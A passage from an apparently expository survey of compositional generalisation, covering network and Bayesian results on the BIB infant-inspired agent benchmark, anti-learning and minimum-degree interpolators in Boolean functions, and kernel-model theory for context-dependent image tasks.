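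Gandhi and colleagues were surprised that BC-MLP tied preferences to places, since objects appear in varied locations in the training episodes, which gives no support for that rule. A possible reason is that the network averages what it encodes from the familiarisation trials. If the agent's directions vary in training, they largely cancel out in the average, so the network never has to learn to ignore a consistent direction like the one in the preference test. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the shortcut differs from those in AGENT, which gave the right answer on training data.

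### Going to the nearer object

In about 70% of trials, BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. Gandhi and colleagues had arranged the scenes so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther away. Choosing the nearer object is therefore right about half the time, and only the predicted movements revealed that the networks tended to do this. If the preferred object had always been farther away, the networks would probably have scored well below 50%.

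Gandhi and colleagues suspect that sequence length contributed to the failure. In the preference training task the objects are next to the agent, so the familiarisation trials are short, and a network that processes moments in order may do poorly on the longer trials in the test. If so, the test contains something new besides the combination of navigation and preference. Other BIB tests also contain new elements, such as agents that take needless detours, which no training agent does, and a green barrier that can surround the object, whereas in training it surrounds the agent. Fu and Liu require every part and rule in a test to occur in training, and by that condition BIB is only partly a fair test of compositional generalisation.

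BC-RNN also may not have learned what it was supposed to combine. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, retrained the networks and found that BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on the preference training task.

### High scores that need only one lesson

A network can score about 99% on tests of efficient paths after training on only one task, so such scores don't necessarily show that it understands rational action. Bortoletto and colleagues trained their network, IRENE, on single-object episodes alone, and it scored 98.4% on path control and 100% on time control. Those training episodes already show agents taking short routes around barriers, and the efficiency tests also have one object.

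The irrational-agent test shows whether a model uses a particular agent's past behaviour or predicts short paths for every agent. Both videos show an inefficient path, and only the agent's past behaviour differs. BC-RNN scored 56.5% and Video-RNN scored 50.1%. Both kept predicting efficient movement for agents that had taken detours in all eight familiarisation trials.

The scores of 74% to 82% on inaccessible goals have a similar explanation, which Stojnić and colleagues give for Video-RNN. Suppose a network has learned only that agents go to objects and that barriers block them. When one object is accessible, it can predict the path with confidence. When both are accessible, it divides its prediction between them and makes a larger error whichever one the agent goes to. Both objects are accessible in the implausible video, so the network gets the pair right without having learned which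 object the agent prefers. IRENE scored 77.8% on this test after single-object training, in which no agent has a choice of objects.

The three networks scored only 47% to 63% on the instrumental tests in which the barrier blocks the object. A rule of going straight to the object fails in those tests, though it works when the barrier is absent or out of the way.

### What 11-month-old infants expected

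BIB was designed so that infants could take the same tests. Stojnić and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measured how long they looked at each ending. The first experiment tested 26 infants on preference and efficiency. The second, which was preregistered, tested 58 infants on six tasks, although not every infant completed all six.

| Task | Did infants look longer at the implausible ending? | p-value, first experiment | p-value, second experiment |
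|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | yes | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Efficient agent | yes | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Multi-agent | no clear difference | – | 0.071 |
| Inaccessible goal | no clear difference | – | 0.891 |
| Inefficient agent | no clear difference | – | 0.119 |
| Instrumental action | no clear difference | – | 0.853 |

The infants expected agents to pursue objects, not places, and to take efficient paths. The preference result in the second experiment would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing six tasks, but it replicates the result of the first experiment.

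The design of the videos may explain the results on the other four tasks. In the multi-agent task, infants looked slightly longer at the plausible ending, perhaps because a new agent appeared only there. Earlier studies that found agent-specific expectations had shown the new agent in both endings. In the inaccessible-goal task, infants may have taken the changed barriers to mean a different place, where the agent's old goal need not apply. Infants also had no experience with the key, whereas earlier studies showed them familiar actions, such as pulling a cloth to get a toy.

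Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new setting. They base this on finding no significant difference between infants' responses to efficient and inefficient agents (p = 0.484), which is weak evidence that the responses were the same. If the conclusion is correct, BIB's irrational-agent test treats an expectation that infants have as wrong.

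None of the three networks resembled the infants. Across the six tasks, their standardised surprise scores differed from the infants' by a root-mean-square error of 0.30 to 0.49, compared with 0.14 for a hypothetical model with no expectations. This comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage, because the infants showed no clear expectation on four of the tasks, and a model without expectations automatically comes close to them there. A model that got every BIB pair right could also have a large error.

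*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes AI models in such comparisons as often targeting locations, but of these three networks, only BC-MLP did. Even so, in the preference tests the infants formed an expectation about an unfamiliar shape after eight short videos, while the networks did not after thousands of training episodes.

### A Bayesian model that keeps track of each agent

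Tan and colleagues solved most of BIB by building in what the networks had failed to learn. Their model uses inverse planning, as BIPaCK does, and also accumulates evidence about each agent over several trials. For each agent, it estimates θ, the probability that the agent will choose each object, and β, the agent's efficiency. The model is "hierarchical" because these lasting traits determine the agent's goal and path in each trial.

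With two objects, all values of θ are equally likely at the start. If an agent has chosen an object k times in n trials, the probability that it will choose that object next is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After an agent has visited the heart eight times, the model gives another visit a probability of 9/10. For a new agent, the probability starts at 1/2 because the model learns about each agent separately. If barriers enclose the heart, the model rules it out and gives the star a probability of 1.

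An agent's efficiency, β, determines how it moves towards its goal. As in the model by Chandra and colleagues, the agent chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The utility is minus the length of the shortest route that begins with that move, where a straight step has length 1 and a diagonal one √2. If one move begins a route of length 5 and another a route of length 7, an agent with β = 0.8 is about five times as likely to choose the first, while an agent with β = 0.2 is only 1.5 times as likely. Seeing an agent take eight detours makes a low β more probable, so a ninth detour causes little surprise.

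The model measures surprise in three ways: how much its estimate of the goal changes during the test, how much its estimate of efficiency changes, and how improbable the observed movements are. It converts each measure into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three. The next table shows the calculation of the goal measure for an agent that reaches the star, assuming its earlier goals were clear. The plausibilities use the published weights, with the sign chosen so that more surprise means less plausibility.

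| Test video | Probability of the star beforehand | Change when the agent reaches it | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent, both objects accessible | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| New agent, both objects accessible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Familiar agent, heart enclosed | 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |

One calculation gives the right order for the preference, multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tests. The full model scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every test in BIB.

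Tan and colleagues' model had advantages that the first networks lacked. Its main results use exact positions and identities from BIB's data files, although a version that first extracted these from 3D scenes performed similarly. Tan and colleagues also adjusted how the model weighs its three measures against each other, using 220 artificial episodes that resembled the tests and included implausible endings, which BIB's training set does not have. A single measure would not have needed this adjustment, because pairwise accuracy depends only on which video is more surprising.

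Bortoletto and colleagues chose not to compare their network with the Bayesian model for these reasons. The Bayesian model's scores show that explicitly representing preferences, efficiency and planning is enough to solve BIB. They don't show whether a model could learn these from the four training tasks.

### A video transformer learns preferences

A neural network has since done well on the preference test. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a transformer, a network that can relate any part of its input directly to any other part. The model divides each frame into a 21 × 21 grid of patches and keeps the three that changed most since the previous frame. It then compares the test scene with these patches and predicts the agent's next position and the next frame.

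This video transformer scored 80.8% on preference, or 82.1% when surprise was measured by average error. To see which information it used, Hein and Diepold removed one patch at a time. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of the familiarisation trial. The agent reaches its object in those frames, so the patch probably records the object's appearance. Directing the network to moving parts of the scene may have helped it find this moment more easily than the networks that condensed the entire trial.

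The network had more trouble telling agents apart. It scored 49.2% on the multi-agent test, and in 27.9% of cases it drew the familiar agent where the new one should have been. On the irrational-agent test it scored 34.1%, clearly below chance. Its early layers responded differently to efficient and inefficient agents, but this difference almost disappeared in later ones. Hein and Diepold think the remaining bias arose because inefficient agents never occur in training, which made the predictions less certain. The errors were then slightly larger for the agent whose detour should have been less surprising.

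The predicted frames also showed that some correct answers relied on shortcuts. In training, the key was always next to the agent. In 47% of instrumental tests, the network at least partly predicted a first step onto the key, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end of the video, even when no agent had used the key.

### IRENE: a graph network with a transformer

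Bortoletto and colleagues' network, IRENE, starts from BIB's data files. Like ToMnet-G, it processes each scene as a graph, but its edges stand for spatial relations such as "adjacent" or "to the left of", and it uses different weights for different relations. It then averages the nodes into a description of the scene. A transformer condenses the scenes and moves of each familiarisation trial into a summary. IRENE averages the eight summaries, combines the result with the current test scene and predicts the agent's next position.

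| Test | Bayesian model | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficiency: path control | 94.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficiency: time control | 97.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 97.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
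| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 99.7 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

IRENE improved on earlier networks mainly in tasks where the answer depends on which agent is acting or on a blocking barrier. Bortoletto and colleagues replaced parts of IRENE to see which mattered. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered the multi-agent score to 49.7% and the irrational-agent score to 52.4%. Using a simpler graph network also reduced the multi-agent score to chance, but left the irrational-agent score at 89.3%.

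Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the 74.9% on the multi-agent test as an ability to connect preferences with particular agents. The 48.5% on the preference test makes this doubtful, because it suggests that the network cannot tell which object an agent prefers. Hein and Diepold describe the multi-agent test as a pair of videos that both show a move to the nonpreferred object and differ only in who makes it. A network could therefore succeed by making smaller errors for new agents, whichever object they move to. BIB's design also includes new agents that go to the preferred object, and separate scores for those trials would help decide between the two explanations.

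### Which lessons IRENE combined

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on all 15 possible combinations of the four training tasks, which adds the comparison missing from BIB's fixed split. The table shows seven of these combinations.

| Training tasks | Preference | Multi-agent | Inaccessible goal | Path control | Barrier not in the way | Blocking barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 48.5 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 98.1 | 52.4 | 83.5 |
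| All except instrumental action | 49.0 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 63.6 |
| All except single object | 47.0 | 51.4 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 53.6 | 83.5 |
| Preference and multiple agents | 47.7 | 80.4 | 60.7 | 81.7 | 90.6 | 58.0 |
| Preference only | 48.5 | 49.9 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 73.6 | 62.7 |
| Multiple agents only | 46.5 | 51.5 | 73.2 | 97.3 | 91.7 | 49.8 |
| Single object only | 49.9 | 48.9 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 75.8 |

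IRENE's scores on the multi-agent test are the best evidence that it combined lessons. Training on preference or multiple agents alone left it at chance, while training on both raised its score to 80.4%. Adding instrumental action to that pair lowered the score to 51.4%, and then adding the single-object task raised it to 74.9%. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the fall to instrumental action being unrelated to the multi-agent test. That does not explain the recovery, since training on all four tasks still includes instrumental action.

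On the preference test, every selection gave a score between 46.5% and 49.9%. Training on preference did not help, with or without navigation.

On the instrumental tests, networks whose training included instrumental action did better when the barrier blocked the object and worse when it was not in the way. All eight selections with instrumental action scored 83% to 84% with a blocking barrier and 52% to 54% with a non-blocking one, while the seven without it scored 50% to 76% and 74% to 96%. IRENE seems to have learned that a green barrier is a reason to go to the key, without reliably accounting for where the barrier is. Even the blocking-barrier scores should be interpreted cautiously, because the network trained only on single objects reached 75.8% without ever encountering a key.

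### From preferences to beliefs

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (2024) extended BIB with twelve more training tasks and eight test tasks. Li, Yasuda and colleagues trained a transformer to predict video frames, using the training tasks of both benchmarks. It scored 73.7% on BIB's preference test, which supports Hein and Diepold's finding that attention helps on that test.

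The same network scored 21.4% on the blocking-barrier test. It predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had learned to associate the fading with the number of frames that had passed. In training the key is close to the agent, so the timing is right, but in the test the agent has farther to go.

Two of the new tasks test whether a model considers what an agent has seen. An agent repeatedly finds an object in one room, and then a second agent moves the object to another room. The first agent should look in the new room if it watched the move (the true-belief task) and in the old room if it was absent (the false-belief task). The transformer scored 97.5% on true belief and 2.4% on false belief.

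A network that always expected agents to go to wherever the object is would score 100% and 0%. The network's two scores average almost exactly 50%, so reporting only the average would have made nearly perfect use of a wrong rule look like guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may not have understood that walls and screens can hide things from an agent. It could then have assumed that every agent sees the whole grid, which is a safe assumption in all of BIB's original tasks.

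## Logical functions with part of the input space withheld

With AGENT and BIB, researchers have to infer from scores and predicted movements which rule a network has learned. Functions of a few true-or-false inputs make this easier, because researchers can list all the inputs and calculate which rules fit the training data.

The smallest useful example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If +1 stands for false and −1 for true, exclusive-or equals the product x1·x2. Suppose a learner trains on every case except (−1, −1).

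| x1 | x2 | In training? | Right answer, x1·x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −3 |

A linear function a + b·x1 + c·x2 has three adjustable numbers, and the three training cases determine all of them, so the only linear fit is x1 + x2 − 1. On the withheld case it gives −3, which has the wrong sign.

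Nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answer of the most similar training example, makes the same mistake, because the two training cases closest to (−1, −1) each differ from it in one input and both have the answer −1. Both methods also fail when any other case is withheld, so they would score 0% on a test that withheld each case in turn.

### Anti-learning

In *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005) studied data on which most learning algorithms do well in training but systematically worse than chance on new examples. They call this property of the data anti-learning and distinguish it from overfitting. An algorithm that had only memorised accidental details would perform at chance on new examples, whereas in exclusive-or the examples most similar to a new one have the opposite label. *Classification of Anti-learnable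 Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) reports the effect with support vector machines, decision trees, neural networks and several other standard methods.

In *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013) combined exclusive-or operations and their opposites into a function of 12 inputs, with 4,096 possible input combinations. A neural network trained on most of the combinations got about 90% of new ones right. With less training data its accuracy fell below 50%, and with very little it moved back towards 50%. A medium-sized sample may have been enough for the network to learn misleading local patterns but too small for it to learn the whole function.

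The same researchers suspected anti-learning in their data on bowel cancer patients, where most algorithms were slightly worse than guessing at distinguishing stage 2 from stage 3 tumours. Inverting the predictions gave accuracies of 55% to 59% before they applied a further technique, boosting. Each figure is 100% minus the lowest score among five algorithms. The lowest score among five random guessers would usually be below 50% too, so the inverted rule needs testing on new patients.

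A later experiment, in *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets* (Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin, 2020), used three synthetic data sets, two of them built from exclusive-or operations on eight inputs. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, scored 0% on all three when the researchers withheld one pattern at a time. A neural network scored over 90% when they withheld large groups of patterns, but well below 50% when they withheld small ones. Lack of data cannot explain this drop, because withholding fewer patterns leaves more for training. Part of the effect may come from the split itself, since removing one pattern from a balanced set makes its answer less common in the training data. A later section covers related problems described in *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017).

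### Generalisation on the unseen

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, developed a theory that predicts which wrong rule a network will learn in cases of anti-learning. They consider functions of d inputs, each +1 or −1. A set of inputs called the unseen domain, U, is withheld, and the network trains on all the others until it fits them. Its "generalisation on the unseen" is its average error on U. Because training covers everything outside U, this error depends only on which interpolator (a function that fits all the training data) the network learns.

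In the exclusive-or example, (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is zero in all three training cases. Adding any multiple of it to x1·x2 therefore gives another interpolator. Subtracting it once gives the linear function from the table:

x1·x2 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = x1 + x2 − 1.

To rank the interpolators, Abbe and colleagues use the fact that any function of ±1 inputs has a unique expansion

f(x) = Σ c(T) · ∏ xᵢ,

where the sum runs over all sets T of inputs and each product multiplies the inputs in one set. These products are called monomials, and the degree of a monomial is the number of inputs in it. The coefficient c(T) is the average of f times the monomial over all possible inputs. For example, the majority of three votes is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1·x2·x3)/2, which has degree 3.

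The degree profile of a function lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting with the highest. For the majority function it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). One profile is smaller than another if it has the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolator is the unique function with the smallest profile among those that fit the training data.

For exclusive-or, x1·x2 has the profile (1, 0, 0) and x1 + x2 − 1 has the profile (0, 2, 1). The second profile is smaller because its first entry is 0, even though its function has more terms. That function is therefore simpler by the theory's definition, but other reasonable definitions of "simple" would favour the product.

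### Which models learn the minimum-degree interpolator

Abbe and colleagues proved that three types of model learn this function or come arbitrarily close to it. The most general proof is for random features models, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the output weights are trained. These models are closely related to the kernel models used for image tasks in a later section. The proof covers targets that depend on a fixed number of inputs, in the limit of many inputs and features, for activation functions that meet certain conditions.

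This happens because random features contain little of the high-degree monomials. On average, the squared coefficient of a degree-k monomial in a feature shrinks in proportion to 1/dᵏ, so the model needs squared output weights of roughly dᵏ to produce that monomial. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the fit with the smallest total squared weights. Ignoring constants, that total is d² for x1·x2 and 2d + 1 for x1 + x2 − 1. With d = 15 inputs, the totals are 225 and 31, so gradient descent is biased toward the linear function. With two inputs, they are 4 and 5, and the bias can disappear.

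The other two proofs are narrower, covering diagonal linear networks and two-layer linear networks that start from small weights, when the target is linear and one input stays at +1 throughout training. That input has the same effect as the constant term in the last layer, but the constant adjusts quickly, while the input's effect changes slowly because it depends on tiny weights. The constant therefore accounts for the input's contribution first. In Marcus's copying experiment, the fixed input was 0, so its weights could not change. Here they can, but almost no error is left to correct by the time they start to.

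For transformers, the evidence in this work is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on functions of 15 inputs, using every input outside the unseen domain, and then measured the coefficients of the learned functions. Over 10 runs, the averages were very close to the minimum-degree interpolator for all three targets, one of which was exclusive-or. Another was

x1·x2 − 1.25·x2·x3 + 1.5·x3·x1,

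with training restricted to inputs where x1·x2·x3 = +1. On those inputs, the product of any two of the three variables equals the third, so x3 − 1.25·x1 + 1.5·x2 is an equally good fit. On the withheld inputs, each product equals minus the third variable. The lower-degree function then has exactly the right size and the wrong sign every time.

### Why the score can be 0% or 50%

Suppose the target is x1·x2 and x1 is always +1 in training. Every training answer then equals x2, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x2. On the withheld inputs, x1 is −1 and the right answer is −x2, so a network that has learned x2 is wrong on all of them.

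Now suppose the target is the majority of three votes, and the first two voters never both vote −1 in training. Again (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is zero on all the training data. Adding x3/2 times this expression to the majority function cancels its degree-3 term and leaves

(x1 + x2 + 2·x3 − x1·x3 − x2·x3)/2.

When the first two votes are both −1, this equals 2·x3 − 1. The right answer is always −1, because two negative votes are already a majority.

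| Withheld votes | Right answer | Learned function | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 | wrong |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 | right |

The network gets 50% accuracy by following the third voter, not by guessing, so it is wrong whenever that voter disagrees with the other two. The squared error on every withheld input is 4, just as in the x1·x2 example, but the accuracies differ because an error of that size changes the sign only half the time in the majority example. If the target did not depend on the missing variation, for instance if it were x2·x3 and x1 stayed at +1 in training, the same preference would give 100% accuracy.

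*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies that mostly agree with these calculations. An ordinary transformer scored 0% on withheld exclusive-or inputs in all five runs. On the majority task it averaged 60.1%, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points across runs. Four runs near 50% and one near 100% would produce almost exactly those numbers, so the transformer probably learned the true function in one run.

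The theory also accounts for some failures on inputs longer than those in training. Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs. Its value is the product of the inputs, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even. Abbe and colleagues treat the number of −1s as the length of a problem. If no training input has more than r of them, an interpolator of degree r or less exists. For r = 1 it is 1 − 2s, where s is the number of −1s. With two, three and four −1s, this gives −3, −5 and −7, while the right answers are +1, −1 and +1. If answers are scored by sign, a network that learned this function would get 0% on inputs with two −1s and 100% on inputs with three, though it has not learned parity.

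### Where the preference weakens or disappears

Some networks learn a mixture of the minimum-degree interpolator and the true function. For exclusive-or, Abbe and colleagues write the mixture as

(1 − α)(x1 + x2 − 1) + α·x1·x2,

where α is the leakage. They found noticeable leakage in ordinary multi-layer networks and in very wide two-layer networks with a different scaling, and in the multi-layer network it grew with the learning rate. It stayed below 0.5 at every learning rate that allowed stable training. On the withheld case the mixture equals 4α − 3, so its sign is right only when α is above 0.75. Measured by accuracy, all of these networks would still score 0%.

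In other tasks, a small change in leakage can move the score from 0% to 100%. When x1 stays at +1 in training and the target is x1·x2, the network's answer on withheld inputs is (1 − 2α)·x2, which has the right sign once the leakage α exceeds 0.5. Abbe and colleagues tested this with transformers that had no explicit position information and let each position draw only on earlier ones. The average leakage was 0.15 or less in six of eight placements of the two relevant inputs, and 0.47 and 0.55 in the other two. The average functions for those two placements are nearly the same, but they would score 0% and 100% on withheld inputs.

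The number of irrelevant inputs also affects what a network learns. A transformer trained on the parity of four inputs, with one of them held fixed, nearly recovered the true function when there were no other inputs. When Abbe and colleagues added a few irrelevant inputs, the high-degree term shrank and the transformer learned the minimum-degree interpolator instead. Testing a function on its relevant inputs alone therefore does not show what the same architecture will learn when those inputs are part of a larger problem.

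The preference is also less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a transformer on x1·x2 with inputs of −1, 0 and 1, using only cases where at least one of the two inputs was 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x1 + x2 − 1. With a moderate learning rate, the transformer instead learned a function very close to

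½(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²),

which has degree 4. For these inputs, the formula is equivalent to "take the smaller of x1 and x2", a rule that is easy to state in words. Degree is then a poor measure of what this transformer found simple. The rule gives the right answer on only one of the four withheld combinations, (0, 0), so abandoning the low-degree function did not lead the network to multiplication.

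Pushkin and colleagues proved that random features models still learn an interpolator of minimum degree in two non-Boolean settings. In the first, the random weights are very small. In the second, each value is encoded as one of n evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, which generalises +1 and −1. With ordinary numbers and standard weights, a model could fail to learn even a constant target. With x1 fixed at 1, one model learned (2/5)·x1 + 3/5 instead of the constant 1.

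### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly narrowed the claim. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that different architectures can be biased toward low-degree functions of different building blocks. In an example adapted from the paper, the target is 4·x1 + 3·x2, and x2 is always +1 in training. An ordinary random features model would learn 4·x1 + 3. A model that receives only the combination u = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2 has to learn 5u, which equals the target everywhere. This second model succeeds because its designer already knew how the two inputs combine.

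Chen and colleagues applied this idea to simplified attention models. If every position has its own parameters, positions that training never used contribute nothing at test time, but if parameters depend on the distance between positions, the model can reuse on long inputs what it learned on short ones. They also explain that a few long training examples can help so much because they rule out interpolators that ignore the later positions. This does not contradict their proof that no algorithm can succeed on every target without prior assumptions, because adding those examples means the category is no longer completely withheld.

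Two papers from 2026 support the view that transformers are biased towards simple functions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, and reports that the bias persists after training. A function's sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change its answer if flipped one at a time. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any input changes its answer. Lintilhac's *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for the minimum-degree hypothesis came from experiments and much simpler architectures. It then gives conditions under which transformers provably generalise well on low-degree targets, assuming an idealised learner. Neither paper proves that a trained transformer will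 learn the minimum-degree interpolator when a category is withheld.

### Adding a penalty for asymmetry

One way to correct the preference for low-degree functions is to penalize the network for breaking a symmetry that the true function has and the minimum-degree interpolator lacks. Abbe and colleagues tested this on a function that arranges 15 inputs in a circle and adds up the products of every three neighbouring inputs. They withheld all cases in which the first three inputs are −1. A transformer trained without the penalty replaced the first product with a lower-degree expression that is off by 8 on the withheld cases. These make up one eighth of all cases, so the average squared error over all cases should be 8²/8 = 8, and the measured value was 8.14.

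The penalty is the average of (f(x) − f(π(x)))², where x is a random input and π shuffles its positions. It is zero when the network gives the same output for every rearrangement of an input. Moving three −1s from the first three positions elsewhere often produces an input from the training domain, so the network can apply what it learned there. With the penalty, the error fell to 0.95 and the network recovered most of the missing product.

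The penalty made this test easier in one way, because its random inputs include withheld ones, so the network processes them during training, though without their answers. It also made the test harder, because it penalizes any change in the answer when the input is shuffled, while the target stays the same only when the circle rotates. Even a network that fitted the target perfectly would therefore incur a penalty.

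Symmetry helps only if it connects a withheld input to a training input. The next table gives calculated accuracies for the earlier examples, assuming that the network learns the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, either among all functions or only among those that treat all input variables alike.

| Target | Withheld inputs | Lowest-degree fit | Lowest-degree symmetric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
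| x1·x2 | x1 and x2 both −1 | 0% | 0% |
| x1·x2 | x1 is −1 | 0% | 50% |
| Majority of three | first two votes both −1 | 50% | 100% |

In the first row, swapping the inputs leaves (−1, −1) unchanged, and x1 + x2 − 1 is already symmetric. In the second, swapping turns (−1, +1) into a training case but leaves (−1, −1) unchanged. In the third, training also includes two negative votes and a positive one in a different order, which corrects the mistake.

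### The degree curriculum

Abbe and colleagues also used the preference for low degree to speed up learning. Their degree curriculum first trains a network on inputs with few −1s, and adds inputs with more of them once the training error is small. At each stage the network can fit the data with a function of limited degree. The next stage requires higher-degree terms that extend those the network has already found. Learning these is easier than finding a product of many inputs from scratch.

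They tested this with multi-layer networks on the parity of 16 inputs, where the curriculum advanced by four −1s at a time, and of 30 inputs, where it advanced by one. The curriculum reduced the number of examples the networks needed. Without it, the network did not learn the parity of 30 inputs even from 100,000 examples.

The curriculum's last stage uses the full range of inputs, so the method does not solve the problem of a withheld category. If training stopped at inputs with at most r entries equal to −1, the network would again tend to learn a function of degree r and fail on inputs with more such entries. The method is useful when examples of every kind are available but the network has trouble learning from them all at once.

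### Building in which inputs belong together

Ma and colleagues added an adjustable mask to the transformer's attention scores, which determine how much each position draws on each of the others. The mask's starting values favour the connections relevant to the task and weaken the rest. With the mask, the transformer reached 100% accuracy on withheld inputs for both exclusive-or and majority in all five runs.

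Their controls show that the improvement came from the information in the mask. A mask with as many adjustable values but a random starting point left accuracy on exclusive-or at 0%. A correct mask that stayed fixed during training averaged 80%, which means it worked in four of the five runs. When Ma and colleagues instead used the transformer's ordinary weights to produce the same initial attention pattern, training soon overwrote it and accuracy stayed at 0%.

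The mask did not solve every task. On the sum of three products described earlier, it reduced the squared error on withheld inputs from 15.0 to 5.4, which is still far from correct. It also requires someone to know in advance which inputs interact, which Ma and colleagues describe as effectively an "oracle assumption". The designer can read the interactions off the formula for a logical function, but it is much less clear what the mask should contain in a domain such as language.

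## Image tasks in which context decides which feature matters

The components in the previous section were mostly true-or-false values. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) developed a theory for components that can take many values, such as which digit appears in a picture, and tested it on image networks. In their main example, the components are a context and two features, and the context determines which feature sets the right answer.

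### How a kernel model treats a new combination

The theory covers kernel models, which make a prediction by comparing a new input with every training example. The output is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ),

where K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between x and training example i, and training sets the numbers aᵢ. A neural network is a kernel model if training changes only its last layer. It comes close to being one if it is very wide or starts from large weights, because training then hardly changes its internal features.

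Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They regard this as the best case for compositional generalisation, because the model cannot gain anything from two components that happen to look alike. They also prove that this property still holds after the inputs pass through a very wide network with random weights.

With two components, let the similarity be κ0, κ1 or κ2 when two inputs share none, one or both. A new combination shares at most one component with any training example, so its output is

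f(new) = κ0·A + (κ1 − κ0)·A1 + (κ1 − κ0)·A2,

where A is the sum of all the aᵢ, A1 is the sum over training examples with the same first component, and A2 is the sum over those with the same second component. The first term is a constant, the next depends only on the first component and the last only on the second. The model can therefore only add a value for one component to a value for the other.

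On a new input, a kernel model adds up one value for each component and one for each conjunction (a particular combination of components treated as its own feature) that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. When inputs have more than two components, the conjunctions include partial combinations. Training examples get an extra term for their full combination, so the model can still learn any training set.

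### Tasks that sums can and cannot solve

One task this rules out is transitive equivalence. A model learns that A matches B and B matches C, and should infer that A matches C. Likewise, D matches E and E matches F. Let a positive output mean "match", and suppose that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. Because the model adds one value per item,

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C).

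The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. Exclusive-or creates the same conflict, and the minimum-degree interpolator from the previous section, x1 + x2 − 1, is also a sum of this kind.

Transitive ordering looks similar but is possible. If A beats B and B beats C, the model can give each item a rank and compare two items by subtracting one's rank from the other's.

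The context task is also possible. The withheld inputs combine two features that never occurred together in training, but each feature did occur with each context. A model can therefore store the right answer for the conjunction of the context and the relevant feature, and zero for the conjunction of the context and the irrelevant one. The task would become impossible if two different cues stood for the same context and some features had never appeared with one of them, because the model would then lack a value for a conjunction it needs.

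### Counting the context shortcut

In the task used for the theory, each feature has six possible values, three in class 1 and three in class 2. With two contexts, that makes 72 combinations. The hardest split, CD-3, withholds every case in which feature 1 is in class 2 and feature 2 is in class 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Cases per context | In training? | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
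|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 | class 1 | 9 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| class 1 | class 2 | 9 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| class 2 | class 2 | 9 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| class 2 | class 1 | 9 | no | 2 | 1 |

The answer is class 1 in 18 of the 27 training cases in context 1, and class 2 in 18 of the 27 in context 2. A model that ignored both features and gave the more common answer for each context would be right on 2/3 of the training data but wrong on all 18 withheld cases.

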